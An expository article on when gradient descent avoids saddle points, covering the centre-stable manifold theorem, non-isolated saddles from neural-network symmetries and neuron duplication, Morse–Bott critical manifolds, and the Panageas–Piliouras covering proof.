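# Saddle points that are not isolated or not strict: when gradient descent still avoids them

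## Background: why gradient descent avoids isolated strict saddles

Gradient descent is a method for lowering the value of a function by repeated small steps downhill. Given a smooth function f on ℝᵈ, the space of d real coordinates, and a step size α > 0, it turns a starting point x(0) into a sequence by the rule

x(k+1) = x(k) − α∇f(x(k)).

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first partial derivatives of f at x, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. In machine learning, f is usually a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, and x is the list of the model's adjustable numbers. Shrinking the step size towards zero gives gradient flow, the differential equation x'(t) = −∇f(x(t)), whose solutions move continuously in the direction of steepest descent.

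Both processes are stationary at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Some critical points are local minima, which the user hopes to reach, and some are local maxima. The rest are saddles, which have both higher and lower values of f arbitrarily close by. The gradient approaches zero near a saddle, so gradient descent slows down there and could converge to it, as it does in long-standing textbook examples. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that this has probability zero from a random start if the saddles are isolated from one another and curve downwards in at least one direction.

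The Hessian ∇²f(x), the d × d matrix of second partial derivatives, makes "curve downwards" exact. It is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues with perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of f along its eigenvector. At a critical point p,

f(p + v) = f(p) + ½ vᵀ∇²f(p)v + terms smaller than |v|².

A strict saddle is a saddle whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, and the number of negative eigenvalues is its Morse index. The Hessian at a non-strict saddle has no negative eigenvalues, so any decrease in the function near it comes from terms above second order. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) also counts local maxima as strict saddles, which is harmless because a minimisation method should avoid maxima too.

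A set in ℝᵈ has measure zero, or is a null set, if for every ε > 0, countably many balls of total volume less than ε can cover it. A line in the plane and a surface in space are both null sets. A starting point drawn from a probability density lands in a given null set with probability zero. A countable union of null sets is also null, because we can cover the first set with balls of total volume less than ε/2, the second with balls of total volume less than ε/4, and so on. An uncountable union may not be null. For example, the whole plane is a union of vertical lines. The stable set of a critical point p is the set of starting points whose trajectories converge to p. An algorithm avoids a set of saddles if the union of their stable sets is null.

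### A saddle in two dimensions

The function f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2 has gradient (x, −y), so its only critical point is the origin. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. With step size α = 0.1, one step of gradient descent sends (x, y) to (0.9x, 1.1y), and k steps send it to (0.9ᵏx, 1.1ᵏy).

A trajectory that starts at (1, 10⁻⁶), just off the x-axis, approaches the saddle for about 69 steps and comes within about 0.001 of it. By then the growing y-coordinate has caught up with the shrinking x-coordinate, and the trajectory turns away. It reaches y = 1 after about 145 steps, because 1.1ᵏ = 10⁶ gives k = 6 ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 145. Only a start with y exactly zero converges to the saddle, so the stable set is the line y = 0, which has no area. Avoidance in this sense does not limit how long escape takes. On some functions it can take exponential time, as Du, Jin and colleagues show in *Gradient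 Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*.

The same calculation works for any quadratic. If f(x) = ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ², the i-th coordinate after k steps is (1 − αλᵢ)ᵏ times its starting value. Coordinates with small positive λᵢ shrink and coordinates with negative λᵢ grow. Recht (2016), in the blog post *saddles again*, uses this formula to explain that examples of convergence to a saddle are fragile because the starting point must be zero in every coordinate with negative curvature, and even a tiny change to one of those coordinates prevents convergence.

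The argument for a quadratic does not extend directly to a general f, for two reasons. Near a saddle, f is only approximately quadratic, so the set of bad starting points is curved, not a flat subspace. And a random starting point is usually far from the saddle, where the quadratic approximation is uninformative. Lee and colleagues solved the first problem with a classical theorem on dynamical systems and the second by running gradient descent backwards.

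### The centre-stable manifold theorem

Roughly, the theorem replaces the flat subspace of the quadratic case with a curved surface of the same dimension near the fixed point. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, trace the rigorous analysis to Hadamard in 1901 and Perron in 1929. Optimisation papers usually cite the version in an appendix to Shub's *Global Stability of Dynamical Systems* (1986). Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, quote it as follows.

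Let p be a fixed point of a map h, so that h(p) = p. Suppose that near p the map h is continuously differentiable and has a continuously differentiable inverse; such a map is a local diffeomorphism. Let Dh(p) be its matrix of first derivatives at p, and split the space as

ℝᵈ = Eˢ ⊕ Eᶜ ⊕ Eᵘ,

where the three subspaces belong to the eigenvalues of Dh(p) with absolute value below 1 (stable), equal to 1 (centre) and above 1 (unstable). Then there are a ball B around p and a smooth surface W through p such that

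- W has the dimension of Eˢ ⊕ Eᶜ and is tangent to it at p;
- h(W) ∩ B ⊂ W, so a point of W can leave W only by leaving B;
- if hⁿ(x) ∈ B for every n ≥ 0, then x ∈ W.

W is the centre-stable manifold of p. The saddle proofs rely mainly on the third clause, which says that any trajectory that stays in the ball B for all future time lies on W from the start. The trajectory need not converge to p or to any other point. The converse can fail, because W can contain points whose trajectories leave B. For f = y³ − x², the manifold at the origin is the line x = 0, and trajectories that start on that line with y < 0 move away from the saddle along it.

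Muşat and Boumal give a short explanation of the third clause. W is the graph of a function over the directions Eˢ ⊕ Eᶜ. Let V(x) be the gap between x and this graph, measured along Eᵘ. While the trajectory stays in B, each step multiplies V by at least μ − 2ε, where μ is the least factor by which the linear part Dh(p) stretches vectors in Eᵘ, and ε bounds how strongly h deviates from that linear part. Close enough to p, the deviation is small enough that μ − 2ε exceeds 1. A nonzero gap would therefore grow without limit, which is impossible inside a ball, so the gap is zero. In the example with step 0.1, the gap is |y| and the factor is 1.1.

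For gradient descent the map is g(x) = x − α∇f(x), whose fixed points are exactly the critical points of f. Its derivative is Dg(p) = I − α∇²f(p), so every Hessian eigenvalue λ gives an eigenvalue 1 − αλ of Dg(p). This is above 1 when λ is negative, exactly 1 when λ is zero, and between 0 and 1 when λ is positive and α < 1/λ. The dimension of W is then d minus the Morse index. At a strict saddle the index is at least 1, so W has dimension at most d − 1 and therefore measure zero. Zero eigenvalues do not change this, because W already includes the centre directions they add.

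### The 2016 theorem and its proof

Lee and colleagues assume that f is twice continuously differentiable and that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Equivalently, every Hessian eigenvalue everywhere lies between −L and L. They take a constant step size 0 < α < 1/L and a random start drawn from a density. Under these assumptions:

- for each strict saddle p, the probability that gradient descent converges to p is zero;
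- if all saddles are strict and there are at most countably many of them, as there are when each is isolated, the probability of converging to any saddle is zero.

The proof starts with a trajectory that converges to the saddle p. From some step m onwards, the trajectory stays in the ball B of the centre-stable manifold theorem, so x(m) lies on W by the theorem's third clause. W is a null set because the saddle is strict. This part of the proof doesn't require p to be isolated, but it does require f to be twice continuously differentiable, so that g has a continuous derivative. Shub's version of the theorem also requires g to be invertible near p.

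The argument then moves from x(m) back to x(0). The start lies in g⁻ᵐ(W), the set of points that m steps of gradient descent carry into W, and this set has to be null as well. Here Lee and colleagues use the Lipschitz gradient and the bound α < 1/L. If two points x and y had the same image under g, then

‖x − y‖ = α‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ αL‖x − y‖,

and since αL < 1 this forces x = y. Every point y is also the image of some point, namely the minimiser over x of ½‖x − y‖² − αf(x). That expression is strongly convex when αL < 1, so it has exactly one minimiser, and setting its gradient to zero gives x − α∇f(x) = y. Finally, the determinant of Dg is the product of the factors 1 − αλᵢ, all of them positive, so the inverse of g is continuously differentiable. On a small enough region such a map stretches distances by at most some factor K, and hence volumes by at most Kᵈ. A cover of W with tiny total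 volume becomes a cover of its preimage with tiny total volume. Repeating this m times shows that g⁻ᵐ(W) is null.

The step m depends on the starting point, so the stable set of p lies in the union of g⁻ᵐ(W) over m = 0, 1, 2, …. This is a countable union of null sets and therefore null, which proves the result for one saddle. To cover all saddles, Lee and colleagues take a further union over them, and this is the only step that uses isolation. Each isolated saddle has a ball around it that contains no other saddle. Halving the radii makes these balls disjoint, and each contains a point with rational coordinates, so there are only countably many saddles. If the saddles fill a curve, the union is uncountable and could in principle have positive volume.

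Without the condition on the step size, gradient descent can fail to avoid an isolated strict saddle. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, construct a smooth function on the plane that equals (x² − y²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin and (x² + y²)/2 beyond distance 2. With α = 1, gradient descent sends every point beyond distance 2 to the origin in one step. The origin is an isolated strict saddle and its local manifold is a null set, yet its stable set has infinite area. For this function L is at least 1, so α = 1 violates the condition.

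A milder version of the same effect occurs in an example that Lee and colleagues take from a textbook by Nesterov, f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). They describe the stable set of the saddle as the x-axis, which is correct near the origin but leaves out points farther away. With α = 0.1, each step takes y to 1.1y − 0.1y³, which is zero at y = ±√11 as well as at y = 0. Points on the lines y = ±√11 reach the x-axis in one step, points on further lines reach those, and the full stable set is a countably infinite family of horizontal lines, which still has area zero. The 2016 theorem does not strictly apply, because the quartic term makes the curvature unbounded, so no constant L works for the whole plane. Panageas and Piliouras avoid this problem by restricting the function to a rectangle that the iteration never leaves.

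The middle step is easier for gradient flow, which has no step size. Musat and Boumal follow the flow for one unit of time and treat the result as a map. If solutions exist for all time, this map is automatically invertible with a smooth inverse. A Hessian eigenvalue λ at a critical point becomes the eigenvalue e^(−λ) of the map's derivative, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is negative. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies the null-set result to a very small neural network under gradient flow. The loss is not smooth where a neuron's weights vanish, so the proof first replaces it near such points with a smooth loss. The remaining stationary points in the relevant region, apart from the desired solutions, are all strict saddles, so for almost every start the weights converge to a desired solution, (v₁, v₂) or (v₂, v₁).

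That last conclusion requires the trajectory to converge. The 2016 theorem excludes strict saddles as limits, but a trajectory might go to infinity or keep moving without converging. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) lists this gap among the limitations of stable-manifold arguments. Lee and colleagues cite a result that the limit exists if the critical points are isolated and the set {x : f(x) ≤ c} is closed and bounded for every c. If all saddles are also strict, the limit is almost surely a local minimum.

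### Isolated, non-degenerate and strict

Three properties of a saddle are easy to confuse. A critical point is isolated if some neighbourhood contains no other critical point. It is non-degenerate if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, and degenerate otherwise. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, whether or not it also has zero eigenvalues. The four functions below show how these properties differ, and the last column gives the starting points from which gradient flow converges to a saddle.

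| Function | Saddles | Hessian eigenvalues there | Isolated | Non-degenerate | Strict | Starts that converge to a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² on ℝ² | the origin | 2, −2 | yes | yes | yes | the line y = 0 |
| y⁴ − x² on ℝ² | the origin | 0, −2 | yes | no | yes | the line x = 0 |
| y² − x² on ℝ³ | the whole z-axis | 2, 0, −2 | no | no | yes | the plane x = 0 |
| x² + y³ on ℝ² | the origin | 2, 0 | yes | no | no | the half-plane y ≥ 0 |

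A non-isolated critical point is always degenerate. Suppose critical points p₁, p₂, … different from p converge to p. The directions from p to pₙ are unit vectors, so some subsequence of them converges to a unit vector u. Since the gradient vanishes at p and at every pₙ,

0 = ∇f(pₙ) − ∇f(p) = ∇²f(p)(pₙ − p) + terms smaller than ‖pₙ − p‖.

Dividing by ‖pₙ − p‖ and taking the limit gives ∇²f(p)u = 0, so u is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. When the critical points form a curve, u is tangent to the curve; for y² − x² on ℝ³, it points along the z-axis. The converse is false. The Hessian of y⁴ − x² at the origin has a zero eigenvalue in the y-direction, but the gradient (−2x, 4y³) is zero only at the origin.

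Non-strict saddles are also always degenerate, as Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) note in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*. If the Hessian has no negative or zero eigenvalues, all its eigenvalues are positive and the point is a local minimum. So a non-degenerate saddle is both isolated and strict, and its stable set under gradient flow is a smooth disc of dimension d minus the Morse index. We can conclude little from degeneracy alone, since the last three functions in the table are all degenerate and behave quite differently.

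For y² − x² on ℝ³, each saddle (0, 0, c) attracts only the line x = 0, z = c. Together these lines form a plane, which has measure zero, but the 2016 proof does not establish this because its union over saddles is uncountable here. Panageas and Piliouras removed this limitation within months by covering the saddles with countably many of the balls B.

By contrast, gradient descent on x² + y³ converges to the saddle at the origin from half of all nearby starting points, provided the step size α is small enough for x to converge. Under gradient flow, y obeys y' = −3y², with solution y(t) = y(0)/(1 + 3y(0)t), which tends to zero from every positive start. Under gradient descent, y also tends to zero from starts with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1/(3α). The centre-stable manifold theorem still holds at this saddle but gives no information, because there are no unstable directions and W therefore has the full dimension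 2.

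## How saddles come to form curves and surfaces

The saddles of y² − x² on ℝ³ fill a line because the function does not depend on the third coordinate. Few practical loss functions are independent of a single coordinate, but many stay constant when several coordinates change together in a particular way, which also keeps their critical points from being isolated. This happens in neural networks and matrix factorisation, where isolated saddles are the exception. The redundancy can come from a continuous symmetry of the loss or from duplicate neurons.

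### Symmetries of the loss

Suppose T is a smooth, invertible change of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged, so that f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides gives

DT(x)ᵀ∇f(T(x)) = ∇f(x).

Suppose T is a smooth change of parameters that leaves the loss unchanged, and its derivative matrix DT(x) is invertible. Then if x is a critical point, T(x) is one too. If T belongs to a continuous family of such changes, applying the family to x traces out a curve or surface called the orbit of x, and every point on it is critical and has the same loss. Taking second derivatives shows that the Morse index, the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, is also constant on the orbit, so if x is a strict saddle, every point on its orbit is too.

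Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) have a symmetry of this kind. A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a turns the input z into a·max(0, w·z). Replacing w with sw and a with a/s, for any s > 0, leaves the output unchanged because the two factors cancel. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) writes out the general case, in which each hidden neuron of a deep network has its own factor s. With H hidden neurons, an orbit can have up to H dimensions. Wherever the loss is twice differentiable, the Hessian at a critical point is zero along the orbit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that if the orbit has full dimension, the rank of this Hessian is at most the number of parameters minus H. If a symmetry holds only approximately, the flat directions curve slightly,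 and *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the many tiny Hessian eigenvalues of deep networks to this slight curvature.

A loss with a symmetry can still have isolated saddles, because an orbit can be a single point. The loss ½(aw − 1)² has the rescaling symmetry, and its minima form the hyperbola aw = 1. Its only saddle is the origin, which rescaling leaves in place. This saddle is isolated and strict, with Hessian eigenvalues 1 and −1.

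In matrix factorisation the symmetry is rotation. The task is to approximate a given symmetric matrix M by UUᵀ, and the product does not change if we replace U with UR for a rotation matrix R, since RRᵀ is the identity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, show that this symmetry produces infinitely many non-isolated strict saddles. A small case is enough to see them. Let M be the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, let U be a 2 × 2 matrix with rows r₁ and r₂, and let f(U) be a quarter of the sum of squared entries of UUᵀ − M:

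f = ¼[(|r₁|² − 2)² + 2(r₁·r₂)² + (|r₂|² − 1)²].

The matrices with |r₁| = √2 and r₂ = 0 form a circle of critical points where UUᵀ reproduces the larger eigenvalue of M but not the smaller one. At every point of the circle, the Hessian has eigenvalues 4, 1, 0 and −1. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to moving around the circle, and −1 corresponds to growing r₂ at right angles to r₁. On a second circle of critical points, where r₁ = 0 and |r₂| = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2, 0, −1 and −2.

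### Duplicated neurons

Smooth activation functions such as tanh lack the rescaling symmetry of ReLUs, but networks that use them still have continuous families of saddles. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) identifies these families by comparing a network with one that has an extra neuron.

Take a network with one hidden layer and output F(z) = Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·z), where σ is the activation function. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to the output; for squared error, it is proportional to the prediction error. At a critical point, a neuron with output weight a ≠ 0 and input weights w satisfies

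Σ rᵢσ(w·zᵢ) = 0 and Σ rᵢσ'(w·zᵢ)zᵢ = 0.

Suppose we replace this neuron with two copies that have input weights w and output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. Their contributions add up to aσ(w·z), so the network's output is unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to either output weight is the first sum above. The derivatives with respect to the two sets of input weights are the second sum times γa and (1 − γ)a, respectively. All of these derivatives are zero for every real γ, so a critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points in the wider one.

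A second-order calculation shows which points of the line are saddles. Move the input weights of the first copy by (1 − γ)tq and those of the second by −γtq, where q is a fixed direction and t is small. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by

½γ(1 − γ)t² qᵀAq + terms of order t³, where A = a Σ rᵢσ''(w·zᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside that interval. Suppose the narrow network is at a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian. If A is also positive definite, Fukumizu and Amari's theorem gives local minima for 0 < γ < 1 and saddles elsewhere. If A is negative definite, the minima lie outside [0, 1]. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

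Most of these saddles are strict because qᵀAq gives a direction of negative curvature, but the points γ = 0 and γ = 1 are exceptions. At γ = 0 the first copy has an output weight of zero, so the loss has no curvature in its input weights. The mixed second derivative with respect to the copy's input and output weights is the second sum above, which is zero. The rest of the Hessian comes from the narrow network and has no negative eigenvalue. Both points are therefore non-strict saddles, even when every other point on the line is strict.

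If the narrow network is at a strict saddle instead, every point on the line is also a strict saddle. For each fixed γ, the wider network's parameter space contains a copy of the narrow network's, with the same loss, so the wider network's loss also has a direction of negative curvature at that point.

Fukumizu and Amari also describe lines on which the extra neuron has zero output weight and responds only to its bias, a constant input. Changing the bias moves the network along the line, and every point on the line is a saddle.

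Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat any number of copies under squared error. The output weights become γⱼa with coefficients that sum to 1, so k copies give a flat critical set of dimension k − 1. Starting from a local minimum with nonzero loss, they find the following:

- if A is positive definite, a point of the set is a local minimum exactly when all the coefficients are positive;
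- if A is negative definite, it is a local minimum exactly when one coefficient is positive and the others are all negative;
- if A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point is a saddle.

The construction also works in deeper networks. According to *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a critical point becomes a K-dimensional flat set of critical points in a network with K more neurons, if the output weights in each layer are not all zero. *Embedding Principle* (2021) proves that critical points carry over to wider networks for any data, loss function and activation function. *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (2025) finds some critical points that also carry over but that no known embedding produces.

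Gradient descent can end up on one of these lines if part of the line consists of minima. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five hidden neurons without biases on a regression problem with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of random starts converged to a point with duplicated neurons, on a stretch of minima. Adding biases removed almost all such stretches. This may be because a bias enlarges A, giving it more directions in which its sign can differ. The avoidance theorems rule out convergence only to the saddles on the line, so these results are consistent with them.

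### Morse–Bott functions and the dimension count

A critical manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional set of critical points. It is non-degenerate if the Hessian's only zero eigenvalues are those for directions tangent to the manifold. A Morse–Bott function is a smooth function whose critical points all lie on non-degenerate critical manifolds, where an isolated non-degenerate point counts as a manifold of dimension zero.

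The Morse–Bott lemma describes such a function near a critical manifold C. Let C have dimension c and Morse index m in ℝᵈ. Near any point of C there are smooth coordinates (p, y₋, y₊), with p in ℝᶜ, y₋ in ℝᵐ and y₊ in the remaining d − m − c dimensions, such that C is the set where y₋ and y₊ are both zero and

f = f(C) − |y₋|² + |y₊|².

Banyaga and Hurtubise, in *Morse-Bott Homology*, note a consequence of the lemma: the index is constant on each connected critical manifold.

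If the flow in these coordinates were the gradient flow of this formula, it would leave p fixed, expand y₋ and shrink y₊. A trajectory would then converge to C if and only if it started with y₋ = 0. Each point of C would have a stable set of dimension d − m − c, and the union of these sets would have dimension d − m.

The dimensions are correct, but the lemma does not prove them. Changing coordinates also changes which direction is steepest, so the true flow may bend and drift in ways the formula leaves out. The dimensions follow instead from the stable manifold theorem for normally hyperbolic invariant manifolds, which Fenichel and, separately, Hirsch, Pugh and Shub developed in the 1970s. An invariant manifold is normally hyperbolic if the linearised flow contracts or expands every normal direction faster than it contracts or expands anything along the manifold. Points on a critical manifold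 do not move, so nonzero curvature in the normal directions is enough, at least if the manifold is compact (closed and bounded). The theorem then gives a smooth stable set of dimension d − m near C, divided into one piece of dimension d − m − c for each point of C.

The stable set of the whole manifold has measure zero whenever m ≥ 1, for any c. A larger critical manifold has more points, but each point attracts a correspondingly smaller set. The table applies the count to examples from this section and the previous one.

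| Critical set | d | c | m | Dimension of one point's stable set | Dimension of the whole stable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-axis, for y² − x² | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Circle \|r₁\| = √2, r₂ = 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Circle r₁ = 0, \|r₂\| = 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Minima UUᵀ = M | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

We can check the factorisation rows directly from the gradient flow U' = (M − UUᵀ)U. A matrix of rank one has the form U = bvᵀ, where v is a unit vector. The flow keeps v constant, and b follows b' = Mb − |b|²b. The ratio b₂/b₁ decays like e⁻ᵗ, so if b₁ > 0 then b tends to (√2, 0). For each v, the matrices bvᵀ with b₁ > 0 therefore form a half-plane that converges to the point of the first circle with r₁ = √2v. Together, these half-planes form a three-dimensional set as v varies. No invertible matrix converges to this circle, because the determinant of U grows in absolute value near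 it. Matrices bvᵀ with b₁ = 0 and b₂ ≠ 0 converge to the second circle. The starting points that do not converge to a minimum are exactly the matrices with determinant zero, which form a null set in ℝ⁴.

Abdul Rahman, Karabacak and Wisniewski (2026), in *Double-Bracket Quantum Algorithms for Preparing Multiple Excited States*, use the same theorem to prove that a flow for preparing low-energy quantum states converges. If some energy levels coincide, the critical points may not be isolated. The paper shows that the energy function is Morse–Bott, with finitely many critical manifolds and exactly one manifold of minima. Every other critical manifold has positive index, so its stable set has measure zero. The flow therefore converges to the minima from almost every starting point.

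Compactness is a restrictive assumption for neural networks, because rescaling orbits and duplication lines are unbounded. The covering argument in the next section does not need it.

### Where the Morse–Bott picture fails

A duplication line violates the Morse–Bott condition at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The line is one-dimensional, but at these points the Hessian has an additional zero eigenvalue for each input weight of the unused copy. Martinelli and colleagues observed numerically that some eigenvalues meet at zero at these two points and switch sign.

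The function xy² is a simple model of such a change. Its critical points form the x-axis, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2x. The points with x > 0 are local minima, those with x < 0 are local maxima, and the origin between them is a non-strict saddle. Gradient flow keeps y² − 2x² constant, so a trajectory can reach the origin only along the lines y = ±√2 x, and only from the side where x > 0. The set of starting points that flow to the origin therefore has measure zero, although the theorem on critical manifolds does not apply there.

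The picture also fails where critical manifolds cross. The critical points of xyz on ℝ³ are the three coordinate axes. Every point on them except the origin is a strict saddle; at (x, 0, 0), for example, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0, x and −x. At the origin, where the axes meet, the Hessian is zero. Gradient flow keeps the differences between x², y² and z² constant, so it can reach the origin only from points with |x| = |y| = |z|, and it does so only from those on the four half-lines where xyz > 0. The origin's stable set is again null, but this depends on the function. The non-strict saddle of x² + y³, for example, attracts half of all nearby points.

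### A saddle manifold in a six-neuron network

Luo, Yin and colleagues computed a saddle manifold of this kind in *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds* (2026). Their network had one input and six tanh neurons, each with an input weight, a bias and an output weight, for 18 parameters. They trained it on 15 points from a target function built from two such neurons. Neuron splitting gave a five-dimensional flat set of saddles, where the Hessian had five negative, five zero and eight positive eigenvalues.

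The number of zero eigenvalues equals the dimension of the set, as the Morse–Bott condition requires. By this count, each saddle has an eight-dimensional stable set, and the whole family has a 13-dimensional one in an 18-dimensional space. Gradient descent is therefore a poor way to find these saddles. Luo and colleagues instead used a method that reverses the gradient along the directions of lowest curvature, which makes the saddles attracting. When started near a known saddle, the fastest version reduced the gradient norm to 10⁻¹⁵ in about 5,000 steps. In a related experiment, *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) constructs a 13-dimensional saddle manifold for a network with two inputs.

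The eigenvalue counts of the six-neuron network match the splitting calculation for a single neuron that is at a non-degenerate minimum and is split into six copies. The original neuron's three parameters contribute three positive eigenvalues. Shifting output weight between the copies contributes five zeros. Moving the copies' input weights and biases relative to one another contributes ten more eigenvalues, five positive and five negative if the 2 × 2 matrix A has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

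The same calculation shows that the Morse–Bott condition fails on this set wherever a coefficient is zero, because each copy with a zero coefficient adds two zero eigenvalues and removes one negative and one positive eigenvalue. The convergence theorem of Luo and colleagues assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero, so it can apply only to parts of the set where no coefficient is zero. The saddles are still strict unless five of the six coefficients are zero, which happens at only six points of the five-dimensional set.

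## Saddles that form a continuum: the covering argument

When saddles form a curve or a surface, the 2016 proof by Lee and colleagues still shows that each strict saddle's stable set has measure zero. The proof fails only at the last step, the union over all saddles, because that union is now uncountable. Lee and colleagues left this case open and suggested that saddles might become isolated if points related by a symmetry are treated as one. Panageas and Piliouras repaired the proof without using symmetry.

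### How null sets can add up to a positive volume

The function f(x, y) = y²/2 has gradient (0, y), so every point of the x-axis is critical. One step of gradient descent sends (x, y) to (x, (1 − α)y). If α < 1, the y-coordinate shrinks to zero while x never changes, so gradient descent converges to (c, 0) only from points on the vertical line x = c. Each of these lines has zero area, but together they fill the plane. A random start therefore converges to some point of the axis with probability one, even though the probability of converging to any particular point chosen in advance is zero.

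The critical points of y²/2 are minima, so this does no harm. But a line of saddles can behave in the same way. One example is f(x, y, z) = y²/2 + z³ on ℝ³. Its critical points again form the x-axis, and they are all saddles because z³ takes both signs near zero. Under gradient flow, x stays constant, y decays to zero, and z tends to zero from every start with z ≥ 0. The saddle (c, 0, 0) therefore attracts the half-plane x = c, z ≥ 0, which has zero volume in ℝ³. The union of these half-planes is the half-space z ≥ 0, so gradient flow converges to a saddle from a set of starting points with positive volume, even though each individual saddle attracts a set of zero volume.

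These saddles are non-strict, with Hessian eigenvalues 0, 1 and 0. Knowing that each stable set has dimension at most d − 1 doesn't rule out the same behaviour for strict saddles, because a one-parameter family of surfaces of dimension d − 1 can fill a positive volume, just as the vertical lines fill the plane. A proof has to show that the union of the stable sets of neighbouring strict saddles has measure zero. The dimension count in the previous section proves this for smooth critical manifolds that satisfy the Morse–Bott condition, but many critical sets are not of that kind.

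### The theorem of Panageas and Piliouras

In work circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, Panageas and Piliouras considered a twice continuously differentiable function f on ℝᵈ whose Hessian eigenvalues lie between −L and L everywhere. They proved that if the step size α satisfies 0 < α < 1/L, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has measure zero.

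These are the assumptions of the 2016 theorem, except that the saddles no longer have to be at most countable in number. The strict saddles may form curves, crossing curves, surfaces or more irregular sets, and these may be unbounded. As before, "strict saddle" includes local maxima where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

Even cubic polynomials have no global Lipschitz constant L for their gradients, so Panageas and Piliouras also prove a version that needs this bound only inside an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves.

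### The proof

Let g denote one step of gradient descent. Around each strict saddle p, the centre-stable manifold theorem gives an open ball B(p) and a surface W(p) that contains every trajectory of g that stays in B(p) forever. Since p is strict, W(p) has dimension at most d − 1 and is therefore a null set. W(p) is not unique in general, as *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) notes, but any choice works.

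Every strict saddle lies in its own ball, so the balls cover the set of strict saddles. There may be uncountably many balls, but by Lindelöf's lemma, a standard result in topology, countably many of them are enough to cover the set.

To see why, call a ball rational if its radius and the coordinates of its centre are rational numbers. There are only countably many rational balls, and each strict saddle p lies in one that fits inside B(p). For each rational ball used in this way, we keep one of the balls B(p) that contain it. We keep only countably many balls, and they cover every strict saddle because they contain all the rational balls we used. Call them B₁, B₂, …, with centres p₁, p₂, … and surfaces W₁, W₂, ….

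Suppose that a trajectory converges to a strict saddle p. One of the selected balls, Bᵢ, contains p, although p need not be its centre. Because Bᵢ is open and the trajectory converges to p, the trajectory stays in Bᵢ from some step m onwards, so x(m) lies on Wᵢ.

The surface Wᵢ belongs to pᵢ, but it contains the tail of a trajectory that converges to p, because the centre-stable manifold theorem requires only that the trajectory stay in the ball, not that it converge to the centre. Musat and Boumal credit Panageas and Piliouras with first noticing how useful this is for non-isolated saddles.

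**Going back to the start.** The starting point x(0) lies in the preimage g⁻ᵐ(Wᵢ), which is null because g is invertible when α < 1/L, as in the isolated case. Every start that leads to a strict saddle therefore belongs to

P = ⋃ᵢ ⋃ₘ g⁻ᵐ(Wᵢ), with i = 1, 2, … and m = 0, 1, 2, ….

There are countably many pairs (i, m), so P is a countable union of null sets and is itself null. This completes the proof.

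The set P can be larger than the set of starting points whose trajectories converge to a strict saddle. It contains every starting point whose trajectory eventually stays in one of the selected balls, whether or not the trajectory has a limit.

### Why the proof needs centre directions and a countable cover

Cheridito and colleagues remark that the proof would not work with stable manifolds in place of centre-stable ones. For y² − x² on ℝ³, the stable manifold of each saddle is a line, and countably many such lines miss almost all of the plane x = 0, which they would have to cover. The centre-stable manifold also includes the z-direction, along which the Hessian eigenvalue is zero, so at each saddle it is a two-dimensional piece of that plane.

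More generally, gradient descent started at a critical point in Bᵢ stays there, so Wᵢ contains every critical point in Bᵢ, including all the other saddles. This is how the proof handles the zero eigenvalues that saddles in a continuum always have.

An earlier proof of this kind used a finite cover. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) studied a model of how players change their strategies in a repeated game. They observed that each unstable equilibrium attracts a set of starting points with measure zero, but "their union could have positive measure". They argued that, because the strategy space is compact, finitely many neighbourhoods would cover each set of unstable equilibria.

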